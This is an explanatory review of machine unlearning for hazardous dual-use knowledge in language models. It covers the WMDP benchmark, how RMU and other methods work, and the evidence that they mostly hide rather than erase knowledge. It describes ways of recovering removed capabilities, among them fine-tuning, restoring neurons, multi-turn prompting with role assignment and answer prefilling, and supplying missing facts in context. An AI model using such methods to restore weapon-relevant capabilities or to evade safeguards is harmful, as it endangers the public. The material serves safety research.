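# Can a dangerous capability be removed from an AI system once other capabilities depend on its precursors?

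## The question and the argument behind it

People can use dual-use knowledge for beneficial or harmful ends, and large AI models hold a great deal of it. Virology is the usual example. A model that knows virology well enough to help a laboratory develop a vaccine also knows much of what someone would need to design a deadly pathogen. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives this example in its research post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. Systems that write working code also help people write malware.

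Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The common safeguards are refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, and classifiers, which screen its inputs and outputs. Anthropic notes that both leave the model's knowledge intact and that a determined user may get past them. Removing the capability from the model would be a stronger protection. But by the time anyone finds the danger, useful abilities may depend on the same knowledge.

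### What a model stores

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight, or parameter. Even a small language model today has several billion weights. During training, an algorithm rather than a person sets them, adjusting them whenever the model makes mistakes so that it does better on similar material.

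Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of material for a particular purpose, such as reading radiological images. Fine-tuning takes much less computing. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They later fine-tuned these models on 305 million tokens of biology text to test whether an attacker could teach them what they lacked. This took about 17 hours on two chips. A great many people can fine-tune a leading model that only a few organisations could have pretrained.

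A capability is something a model can do when a user asks in the right way. The weights contain nothing that corresponds to a list of capabilities, so developers find out which ones a model has by testing it. In conventional software, a programmer can often find the function that does a certain job and delete it, but a trained model has no such function to delete. Bengio and colleagues say that the inner workings of models are poorly understood and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

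Researchers have methods, called unlearning, for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard undoing the effect of particular training documents as relatively straightforward. Removing general knowledge that the model picked up from many documents is harder. The hardest abilities to remove are those that arise when a model combines several basic skills, because no identifiable set of training examples is responsible for them. Help with a weapon probably involves such abilities.

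A developer's options after release depend on where the weights are. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access through a website or a programming interface, so it can alter the model, switch it off or screen requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, copy them and modify them. After that, no one can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the existing copies, in the words of the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones.

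### Seven premises

The argument against removal, and against relying on it, runs as follows.

1. A dangerous capability rests on precursors: facts, skills and general abilities that may each be harmless alone.
2. The same precursors serve benign capabilities.
3. If the precursors stay in the model, someone can rebuild the dangerous capability from them.
4. If the precursors go, benign capabilities go with them.
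5. So clean removal, which would take out the dangerous capability for good and leave the rest intact, is unavailable.
6. Once a system is in wide use, the copies in circulation and people's dependence on it prevent anyone from withdrawing it whole.
7. So governance cannot count on rollback, the return of a deployed system to an earlier or more restricted state after someone finds a danger.

Barez and colleagues come close to stating the first four. They distinguish knowledge, which is typically local (a fact, a pattern), from capabilities, which emerge when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different domains. Harmful capabilities can therefore arise from seemingly harmless material. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might reconstruct them from basic programming concepts, and a model that has lost one route to a dangerous chemical might find another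 using the chemistry it retains. Removing the harmless material too would hurt beneficial uses. It might also hurt safety, since a model without a detailed understanding of software vulnerabilities could fail to recognise and avoid them in its own work.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mechanism for that loss. Hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary, sentence constructions and reasoning pathways. If a developer adjusts the weights to impair performance on hazardous tasks without constraining the adjustment, the change spreads through the shared weights and degrades performance on benign science too. The developer must therefore either keep the precursors, which leaves the dangerous capability recoverable, or remove them and lose useful abilities.

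The second half of the argument is that copies of a model and users' dependence on it make it hard to withdraw. Copies are a severe obstacle for open-weight models, and dependence affects hosted models as well. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and coding assistants had become common tools in software development. A company that withdraws a system to remove one capability also takes away everything else its users do with it.

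Two of the seven statements are conclusions: clean removal is unavailable, and governance cannot count on rollback. The other five are empirical, and evidence could overturn any of them. Whether dangerous and benign capabilities share precursors may depend on the model and the domain, so the answer could differ between virology and network attack.

Several of the claims are also matters of degree. The data, computing and skill needed to rebuild a capability vary widely. A hobbyist might manage it in an afternoon, or it might take a laboratory most of a new pretraining run. Removing a capability also harms benign ones to varying degrees, which researchers describe as degrees of entanglement. Anthropic leaves open the possibility that some dual-use capabilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. As for withdrawal, publishing the weights is close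 to an all-or-nothing step, while dependence builds up gradually.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what "clean" means. If it means that nobody could ever restore the capability, whatever their resources, and that no other ability suffers, the conclusion is nearly trivial, because anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything again. A more interesting definition is removal that withstands a given attacker and weakens other abilities no more than users will accept. Measurements are needed to determine whether such removal is possible.

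The argument also depends on two assumptions missing from the list. The first is that the model is already trained. A developer might instead plan ahead, by leaving hazardous material out of the training data or by confining it to a part of the network that the developer can delete later. The second is that rollback means either removing the capability or withdrawing the system, but the host of a model can also restrict who may use it and for what.

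### The WMDP benchmark

Testing claims about what goes on inside a model requires a way to measure hazardous knowledge. Researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark* together with an unlearning method. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). (The first release, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, had 4,157.) Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce. It is still in use, and *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) uses the biology and cybersecurity questions to evaluate its method.

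Li and colleagues wrote proxy questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of hazardous knowledge. They left out questions on how to make a weapon, because publishing those with their answers would help attackers. AI companies' private tests avoid this problem, but they cover only a few specific routes to harm, and outside researchers cannot use them. Research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, for example, is a precursor to developing new viruses. In chemistry, where questions on a topic such as synthesis range from innocent to alarming, they chose questions near the boundary. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a means of infection, so they asked about such components, preferring those with mainly offensive uses. Experts then flagged anything too sensitive, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

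WMDP measures precursors, so it relies on the argument's first premise, that a model without them will also lack the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested this assumption with 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters, scored much the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that WMDP scores track knowledge of more dangerous facts, at least in biology and for one small model. No multiple-choice test can settle whether they also track the ability to use those facts.

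With four options, blind guessing scores 25% on average. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (*s* − 0.25)/0.75. Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on the biology questions before unlearning and 31.2% afterward, which would mean that the share of answers it knew fell from about 52% to about 8%.

The formula assumes that the answer options contain no clues to the correct answer, but on WMDP they do. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. The formula would translate that score into knowing 28% of the answers, even though the rule requires no knowledge of biology. They then removed every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. Scores on the full and reduced sets are not comparable, and if a model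 still scores a few points above chance on the full set, that may reflect test-taking tricks more than knowledge of virology.

An unlearned model may also stay above 25% because some questions test knowledge that the unlearning method didn't target. Unlearning methods usually work from a forget set, a body of texts that represents what the model should lose, and WMDP provides such texts. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the longer words in each correct answer occur anywhere in them. It found at least one match for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences of wording. The test is crude, but it suggests that many of the questions draw on knowledge the model acquired elsewhere. A method could therefore remove everything in the forget set and still leave the score well above chance, and one that pushes the cybersecurity score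 down to 25% has probably also disturbed knowledge that isn't in those texts.

A score at chance is more informative. Li and colleagues take it to mean that the model likely lacks the knowledge it would need to assist an attacker. They do not claim that a high-scoring model could assist one; it may still be unable to combine its facts into the steps that a weapon requires. A low score is evidence of removal only if the model could otherwise have scored higher. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) did not use WMDP because its models, of 64 million and 254 million parameters, were too small to give meaningful results on it.

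The test also covers only what a model can recall unaided. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. These models did poorly on questions about the removed material, but they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself.

WMDP doesn't measure what else a model has lost, so researchers pair it with a test of general knowledge, most often MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from law to college biology. The average MMLU score can hide large losses in individual subjects. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's overall score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its score on the virology questions, which are ordinary exam material, fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%.

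Finally, a model can score at chance and still be easy to restore. The Center for AI Safety presented unlearning as a way to remove hazardous knowledge "altogether", unlike safeguards that teach a model to withhold it. But Li and colleagues report in an appendix that when they applied unlearning to another model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. The forget set contains the material the model was supposed to lose, so the experiment does not show whether the knowledge had survived in the weights or the model had learned it again.

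## What counts as removing a capability

Developers and researchers use "removed" to describe at least four different outcomes. Whether Mistral-7B's cybersecurity knowledge had been removed before fine-tuning restored the score depends on which of these the word refers to.

The mildest form of removal is blocking, by refusal training or filters. It leaves the model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get past the block. A filter even adds knowledge to the system. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that software must be able to recognise Spiderman to keep pictures of him from users.

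Suppression changes the weights so that the model fails to produce the answer even when it isn't refusing. The weights still hold the knowledge the answer requires, so an attacker has to undo the change. Erasure removes that knowledge from the weights, as if the model had never been trained on the material, so an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it.

That teaching may be easy, however. A model that has never seen a certain phone number can learn it from one line of text, and a model that knows all of organic chemistry except one reaction could probably learn the reaction from a few pages. So a fourth outcome is durable removal, in which the capability is absent and remains hard to restore. Erasure doesn't guarantee durable removal, and suppression could come close to it in practice if nobody found an easy way to undo the change.

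Researchers don't use these words consistently. Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" for both filters and changes to the weights, and "removal" only for taking documents out of the training data. Many papers on unlearning claim erasure but measure only whether the model still answers.

### The standard from data deletion

Unlearning research took its definition of success from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. If a company has trained a model on thousands of people's data, destroying the model because one of them objects would be extreme, and training a new one after every request would be prohibitively expensive. Researchers therefore looked for a cheaper way to get the same result as retraining without the erased data.

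Let *D* be the training data, *D_f* the forget set, and *A* the training algorithm, so that *A*(*D*) is the original model. Let *D* \ *D_f* stand for the training data with the forget set taken out. An unlearning procedure *U* takes the original model and the forget set and returns a new model. It succeeds if

*U*(*A*(*D*), *D_f*) ≈ *A*(*D* \ *D_f*).

In words, the unlearned model should match one that the developer trained from scratch without the forget set. The sign is ≈ and not = because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data, with the examples in a different order, give different weights, so the comparison has to be between the probabilities of ending up with one model or another. A common way to make this exact borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any one person's data. For every set *S* of possible models,

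Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D_f*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*A*(*D* \ *D_f*) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, no test could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Larger values allow more of a trace to remain.

Some methods meet the standard exactly by organising the original training so that a later deletion requires repeating only part of it. Bogen and colleagues note that developers cannot apply these methods afterwards to a model trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's large open-weight model Llama 3 405B. Methods proven to meet the standard approximately mostly suit smaller, older kinds of model. Researchers still call retraining the "gold standard" for today's large language models, but developers can rarely afford it.

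The standard is sensible for a phone number or a patient's record, because someone can identify the documents that contain it, but nobody can do that for a capability. A developer can delete a paper on designing viruses, but Bogen and colleagues stress that a general ability such as synthesising a toxic molecule is a pattern the model has drawn from many sources. If the forget set is too narrow, the pattern remains in the rest of the data. If it is wide enough to be safe, it includes a great deal that nobody meant to remove. To be sure of eliminating Spiderman, for example, a developer might have to delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and human figures.

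Bogen and colleagues describe a real model that meets the standard but still has the ability. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so it is a gold-standard model with respect to those images. But the data do include people's holiday photographs, some apparently from Disney World, and CommonCanvas draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse when a user asks for one.

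For dangerous capabilities, this standard can require the unlearned model to keep the very ability that should be removed. Suppose a model trained without the forget set can still work out how to make a pathogen more transmissible. A perfect unlearning procedure must then produce a model that can work it out too, because perfect unlearning means matching the retrained model. A regulator worried about pathogens wants to know what the model can do, and removing the influence of certain documents takes away an ability only if the ability depended on them.

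### Recovery cost

A more useful question for safety is how much it would take to bring the capability back. Recovery cost is the data, computing and skill that an attacker needs for this. For a model *M* and a target score *s* on some test of the capability,

*C*(*M*, *s*) = the lowest cost of any attack after which *M* scores at least *s*.

How hard a capability is to recover depends on how much of it the attacker needs, which may be much less than the original model had. It also depends on access, since someone who can only type questions has fewer attacks available than someone who has the weights, and so will find recovery harder or impossible.

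The effort needed to restore a capability is most informative when compared with the effort needed to teach it to a model of similar size and general ability that never learned the material. If restoring it takes as much effort, the developer has erased the capability for all practical purposes, though whether the removal is durable depends on who the attackers are. If restoring it takes a hundredth as much, most of what the capability needs was still in the model. O'Brien and colleagues made a measurement of this kind when they fine-tuned their filtered models.

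Experiments can only show an upper limit on the effort needed to recover a capability, because nobody can try every attack. A method that has resisted all of last year's attacks may fall to a new one that takes little effort. A claim that a method withstands recovery is therefore more likely to be overturned than a claim that someone has broken it.

The data used in an attack also have to be chosen carefully, because fine-tuning a model on the facts it was supposed to lose, as in the Mistral-7B test, may just teach it those facts again. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues found that some evaluations add substantial new information to the model. They also found that results vary so much between tasks that a finding on one may not hold for another.

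### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published WMDP with an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which soon became the usual point of comparison. In March 2024, TIME's *Researchers Unveil Method to Purge AI of Dangerous Knowledge* called it a "mind wipe", and Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, hoped that such methods would become ubiquitous in future models.

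Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token in a text and passes them to the next layer. These activations encode the information the model has computed so far about the token and its context. RMU interferes with them at one chosen layer, fairly early in the network.

The developer first makes a frozen copy of the model, for reference, and draws a random direction *u* in the space of activations. The same *u* serves throughout. The model then reads passages from the forget set, and a forget loss measures how far its activations are from a large multiple of *u*:

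*L*_forget = average over forget tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖².

Here *h*(*t*) is the list of activations for token *t* in the model being altered, and *c* sets the size of the target. The loss is small when all hazardous text produces the same large, meaningless activations.

Next the model reads passages from the retain set, which in Li and colleagues' experiments was general text from Wikipedia. A retain loss measures how far its activations have drifted from those of the frozen copy, *h*₀(*t*):

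*L*_retain = average over retain tokens of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖².

The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce *L*_forget + α·*L*_retain, where α sets how much weight is given to preserving everything else. It changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. After enough rounds, that layer's output is noise for a passage on virology but almost unchanged for a passage on the French Revolution. Because the later layers depend on this output, the model can answer questions about the French Revolution but not about virology.

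The two losses reward the model for telling hazardous text from ordinary text and producing noise on the hazardous text. They don't reward it for losing any particular fact, such as the structure of a virus. Most of the network stays exactly as it was, including any knowledge stored in the later layers. Because general Wikipedia text contains little virology, the retain loss does almost nothing to preserve harmless virology knowledge, which probably explains why Zephyr-7B's score on ordinary virology questions collapsed along with its score on the hazardous ones.

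*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis of models treated this way, attributes most of the fall in the score to junk that RMU adds to the activations. Removing the junk made much of the knowledge available again, but not all of it, so RMU also does some deeper damage.

RMU's effect also depends heavily on the model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), RMU cut the WMDP biology score of Llama-3.1-8B from 69.8% to 32.9% and lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by two points. On Zephyr-7B, it cut the biology score from 64.5% to 27.4% but lowered MMLU by nine points, where Li and colleagues had lost only one. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the comparison, it failed to lower the biology score, which was 81.5% before and 83.0% after. A variant called Adaptive-RMU worked well on Llama but barely affected Zephyr. These failures may only mean that the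 settings need adjusting for each model. But a developer who reused RMU settings from a published success could end up with an unaltered model.

Unlearning may make a model less useful even when its MMLU score holds steady. Ko, Just and Fleming (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of their test cases.

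### Testing whether the knowledge is still there

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to distinguish knowledge that survived unlearning from knowledge that an attacker taught the model afterwards. They split the facts that an unlearning method was supposed to have removed into two groups, neither of which could be inferred from the other. They simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the model on the first group, then tested it on the second. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, this training should not have helped with the second group. For facts that the model had learned in pretraining, accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

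That percentage slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing contributes to both scores. If a model originally scored 60% on questions with four options, recovering 88% of that means a score of about 53%. Corrected for guessing, the share of answers the model knew would be 47% before unlearning and 37% after the attack, so the attacker would have regained about four fifths of the knowledge. That is still far too much for a method meant to erase it.

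Łucki and colleagues (2024) tested RMU in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They recovered most of the hazardous capability by fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject. Because ten such examples cannot teach a model virology, Feng and colleagues' objection has hardly any force against this result. It has some force against the Mistral-7B test and much less against Deeb and Roger's design.

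The usual explanation for such easy recovery is that unlearning hardly changes the weights. According to *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post by one of the researchers on a later project, most methods leave the structure behind a capability intact and cut only its connection to the output. Fine-tuning then restores the connection because that is the easiest way to reduce the model's errors, much easier than rebuilding the capability. The project's remedy was distillation, which trains a new model on the unlearned model's outputs.

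In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked for hazardous knowledge inside publicly available models that other researchers had applied unlearning to. They did this without teaching the models anything, and used the cybersecurity part of WMDP as the test. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

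Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento sobre* (2026) describes tests of 23 unlearned models. In the standard test, where a model picks one of the letters A to D, their accuracy had fallen towards chance while general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probability each model assigned to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

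They traced the low scores to two mechanisms. The methods with the best results on the standard test work like a backdoor, which in computer security means hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Certain neurons, the network's individual processing units, respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text than they did before unlearning, and stay inactive on other text. Their output is noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. This is close to what RMU's forget loss trains the network to do.

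Other methods act near the model's output. Infobae lists gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set; NPO and SimNPO, which penalise the unwanted answers; and TAR, which was designed to resist tampering. In these models the middle layers seem to work out the right answer and the last layers suppress it. The damage extends beyond cybersecurity text. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reports that neurons active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times stronger, and several hundred times stronger under TAR.

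Shone and Dunlap also tried to reverse the effects of unlearning. In several models, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning put some of the lost answers back in first place, while returning randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. So few neurons are unlikely to have copied the knowledge back in from the original model, given that one of these models has about 460,000. A second experiment restored answers without adding any information about cybersecurity. In models treated with the methods K-FADE and CUT, unlearning shifts the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled this shift, the right answer came first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%.

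Those starting figures are below half, so these models were presumably not among the 14. If so, some of the other nine also held knowledge that the ranking test missed, and 14 is an undercount. There is also a bias in the other direction, because WMDP's answer options contain clues that may have led the original model to some of its correct answers. An unlearned model that can still follow such clues will appear to have kept the knowledge. The floor for the ranking test is therefore probably above the 25% expected from blind guessing, though it would have to be very high to account for scores of 72% to 84%.

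The backdoor mechanism also casts doubt on WMDP as a target for unlearning. Many of the benchmark's cybersecurity questions concern facts outside the forget set, so a method has to react to the whole subject to bring the score down to chance. A detector that responds to cybersecurity text with noise does this. According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap suspect that a technique that truly erased the information might not score well on today's tests. Researchers who choose methods by their WMDP scores may have been favoring methods that detect the subject over methods that erase the information.

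These findings do not show that erasure is impossible. Inc. Russia notes that they concern particular models and methods. The models were public research versions, not the ones Anthropic sells, and Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of them could help with an actual attack. A model that ranks the right answer first may still be unable to state that answer or use it.

### What an outsider can recover by asking

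Restoring neurons or fine-tuning a model requires access to its weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested what someone could get out of an unlearned model using only questions. Microsoft Research described the work for a general audience in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026.

They used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Because the authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from the benchmark's text, so TOFU is one of the few settings where the data-deletion standard is easy to apply. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on all 200 authors and then used four methods to remove two of those authors. Forget Quality, a statistic between 0 and 1, compares the result with a model never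 trained on those two. SimNPO scored 0.999, NPO and a related method called AltPO each scored 0.919, and RMU scored 0.765. By this measure, at least three of the four methods nearly met the standard.

A second language model then asked the 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, revising its prompts when they failed. The styles included invoking authority, assigning the target model a role and giving it the beginning of an answer to complete. A third model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed. It found leaks in 72.8% of replies after NPO, 74.7% after SimNPO, 75.3% after AltPO and 84.3% after RMU. The unprotected base model leaked in 87.5% of replies, so unlearning had prevented few of the leaks.

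In one style, the attacking model's prompts contained only the question and a request for a full factual answer, and the judge still found leaks in 77.5% to 82.5% of replies. Much of the gap may therefore be between the statistic and the model's ordinary behaviour. Forget Quality is based on the probabilities that a model assigns to right and wrong answers, rather than on answers it writes.

It is harder to tell how much the model actually revealed. The judge counted a reply as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a member of the team checked ten replies by hand, the judge was right about seven. In one of the errors, the model wrongly said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer, and the judge scored the reply 0.739. Some correct answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of a recovered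 secret is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which the surname suggests.

A model that had never seen the two authors would thus also have "leaked" at some rate, and 72.8% should be compared with that rate. Gupta and colleagues compare only with the base model. In the other direction, Deeb and Roger warn that tests on facts added by fine-tuning, as all of TOFU's are, may make unlearning look more robust than it is for facts learned in pretraining. The experiment is good evidence that a near-perfect Forget Quality doesn't mean the information is secure, but its percentages are poor estimates of how much survives.

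### Whether suppression is enough

A developer who hosts a model might still rely on unlearning despite these findings, because users cannot repair the model's neurons and can retrain it only if the developer offers fine-tuning. Li and colleagues proposed that companies apply unlearning before serving a closed model, as a defence against users who extract hazardous information through adversarial prompts or fine-tuning services. The unlearning has to prevent prompts from extracting the information, but it has to withstand retraining only if the company offers fine-tuning.

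Some recent methods do fairly well at this. *BLADE* (2026) tests one on TOFU against four kinds of attack available to an outsider: rephrased questions, two standard jailbreak prompts, statistical tests for traces of the forgotten data, and strings of characters optimised by a search algorithm to draw out an answer. In each category, the method was the best or close to the best of those compared. BLADE's performance degraded when the attacker could fine-tune the model on the original forget set. Its jailbreak test used two fixed templates, so it was milder than Gupta and colleagues' test, in which the attacker learns from its failures. Whether BLADE would withstand that attacker is unknown.

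Other groups still aim at resistance to fine-tuning. In *RepSelect* (2026), a measure of hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B, where lower is better, was 0.160 without unlearning and 0.017 with the new method. Five existing methods left it between 0.136 and 0.160. The experimenters had chosen settings for resistance to fine-tuning, so the older methods may have resisted it only by having little effect. The experimenters also designed an attack specifically for this test, but it recovered little, less than ordinary fine-tuning did. So far, the method's own designers have run most of the attacks on it. If other people's attacks also fail, RepSelect will be a real exception to the pattern since 2024.

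A company that hosts a model can also back up suppression by watching for repeated attempts to get around it, closing accounts, and patching weaknesses once someone finds them. With these measures in place, a suppression method that fails one time in a hundred may be tolerable. But this protection lasts only as long as the company keeps the weights to itself. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after an open release, can use every technique that works on the inside of a network, for as long as they like and without the company's knowledge.

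*Token Inoculation*, a July 2026 proposal, leaves hazardous knowledge in the model instead of erasing it. The developer marks the knowledge and puts it behind a gate. Unlike erasure, this could let a company give a vaccine laboratory access while denying it to everyone else. The proposal is also more open than most unlearning work about where the knowledge is. A gate on the company's own servers only has to withstand what users can type. If the company publishes the weights, the gate is released with them, and its value depends on how hard it is to bypass.

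## Precursors: how a removed capability can be rebuilt from what remains

Barez and colleagues warn that even if an unlearning method erased every fact and procedure on the developer's list, the model might still work out how to do the dangerous thing from material that was never on the list, and its new way of doing it could be harder to detect than the old one. Their paper is a review, so the evidence has to come from experiments, nearly all of which use harmless stand-ins such as family trees and puzzles.

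### Facts, skills and general abilities

A precursor may be a fact, such as the temperature at which a compound decomposes. It may be a skill, which is a procedure for a limited class of tasks, such as tracing a program crash to the faulty line. Or it may be a general ability, such as reasoning or planning, that a model uses for almost everything it does. Coding, a precursor of writing malware, is close to a general ability.

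Facts are usually the precursors that can be removed with the least damage to a model's other capabilities, but they are also the easiest to restore, because a user can paste a missing fact into the prompt. A user cannot supply the ability to reason this way, so removing it would thoroughly disable the dangerous capability, but it would also ruin the model. Skills fall in between. Restoring one generally takes practice examples and some training, and a few skills are narrow enough that most users would never miss them. A developer would therefore want to remove a precursor that few benign tasks use and that an attacker cannot easily replace.

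### Supplying what the model lacks

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to explain why removing a concept may achieve little. In the example, a cat is something with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is something big and striped that gallops. A developer perfectly erases the tiger concept but leaves "cat", "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for other animals. A user then writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

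This works because of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to perform a task from a description in the prompt. If *M* is the original model, *M′* the unlearned one and *x* a question about the forgotten subject, the user needs a prompt *p* such that

*M′*(*p* + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*).

No unlearning method can prevent this, because a model never trained on text about tigers would respond to the prompt in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who unlearns hazardous knowledge must also keep filtering users' prompts.

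In the tiger example, however, the user does the difficult part. Anyone who can define a tiger already knows what one is, and an attacker who can supply the missing step of a weapon design needs the model less. The paper's other example is more worrying. A developer erases every mention of the word "bomb", and a user asks for a substance with certain properties. The user describes only the goal, and the model works out the recipe from the chemistry it has kept. Shumailov and colleagues argue that this is possible but do not measure how often a model succeeds, which matters because a model that derives the missing step helps people who could not have supplied it.

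### Facts that follow from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made the idea of derivation exact. Let *K* be the set of facts a model knows and *R* a set of rules for deducing facts from one another. The deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) contains *K* and everything that anyone can reach from it by applying the rules, as many times as necessary. If an unlearning method removes the set of facts *U*, it has deeply unlearned a target fact *k* only if

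*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*).

Suppose a developer wants to remove the fact that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross. If the model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, the target fact follows under the rules of the test. The developer must therefore also remove one of those two facts, and either will do. So there can be several minimal sets of facts to remove. A minimal set blocks every deduction of the target, but stops doing so if the developer restores any fact in it.

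Wu and colleagues score a method on two measures. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, taking whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

recall = max over minimal sets *V* of |*U* ∩ *V*| / |*V*|.

Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that minimal set that the model still knows. A perfect method would score 1 on both.

The researchers invented 100 people connected by 400 family relationships, added 300 biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules of kinship. They taught all this to four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, then applied four unlearning methods to 55 target facts, one at a time. Removing a single target so that it could not be deduced from the remaining facts could require removing more than ten facts. For more than half of the targets, a search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts whose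 removal would be enough.

Gradient ascent, at least, could easily make a model lose only the target fact. But no method on any model reached 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7B did best, keeping 77% of the other facts when recall was at least 0.8. It therefore lost about 160 facts to remove one. Most of the damage was to other family relationships, while the biographies survived fairly well. Even with a recall of 0.8, the model may still be able to deduce the target, since one overlooked pair of facts is enough.

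The test put these methods at a disadvantage by giving each only the target fact, so any related facts they removed were removed by accident. A developer with the whole family tree and the rulebook could compute a minimal set of facts to remove and target it directly. However, finding the best set can take impractically long when there are many facts, and nobody has a complete rulebook for virology. The test also measures what can be deduced from the retained facts, whether or not the model would make the deduction itself. Wu and colleagues have in mind an attacker who asks for the retained facts and makes the deduction.

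Strict deduction is also too narrow a standard. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning made a model much less certain that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto, raising its entropy on that fact, a measure of uncertainty, from 0.25 to 1.13. A second language model could still infer the fact from two others: the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties, and Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. These facts don't prove who designed the building, but they support a good guess. Many more retained facts lead back to the target if such guesses count. Unlearning had also made the model roughly four times as uncertain about the two supporting facts, but this didn't block the inference.

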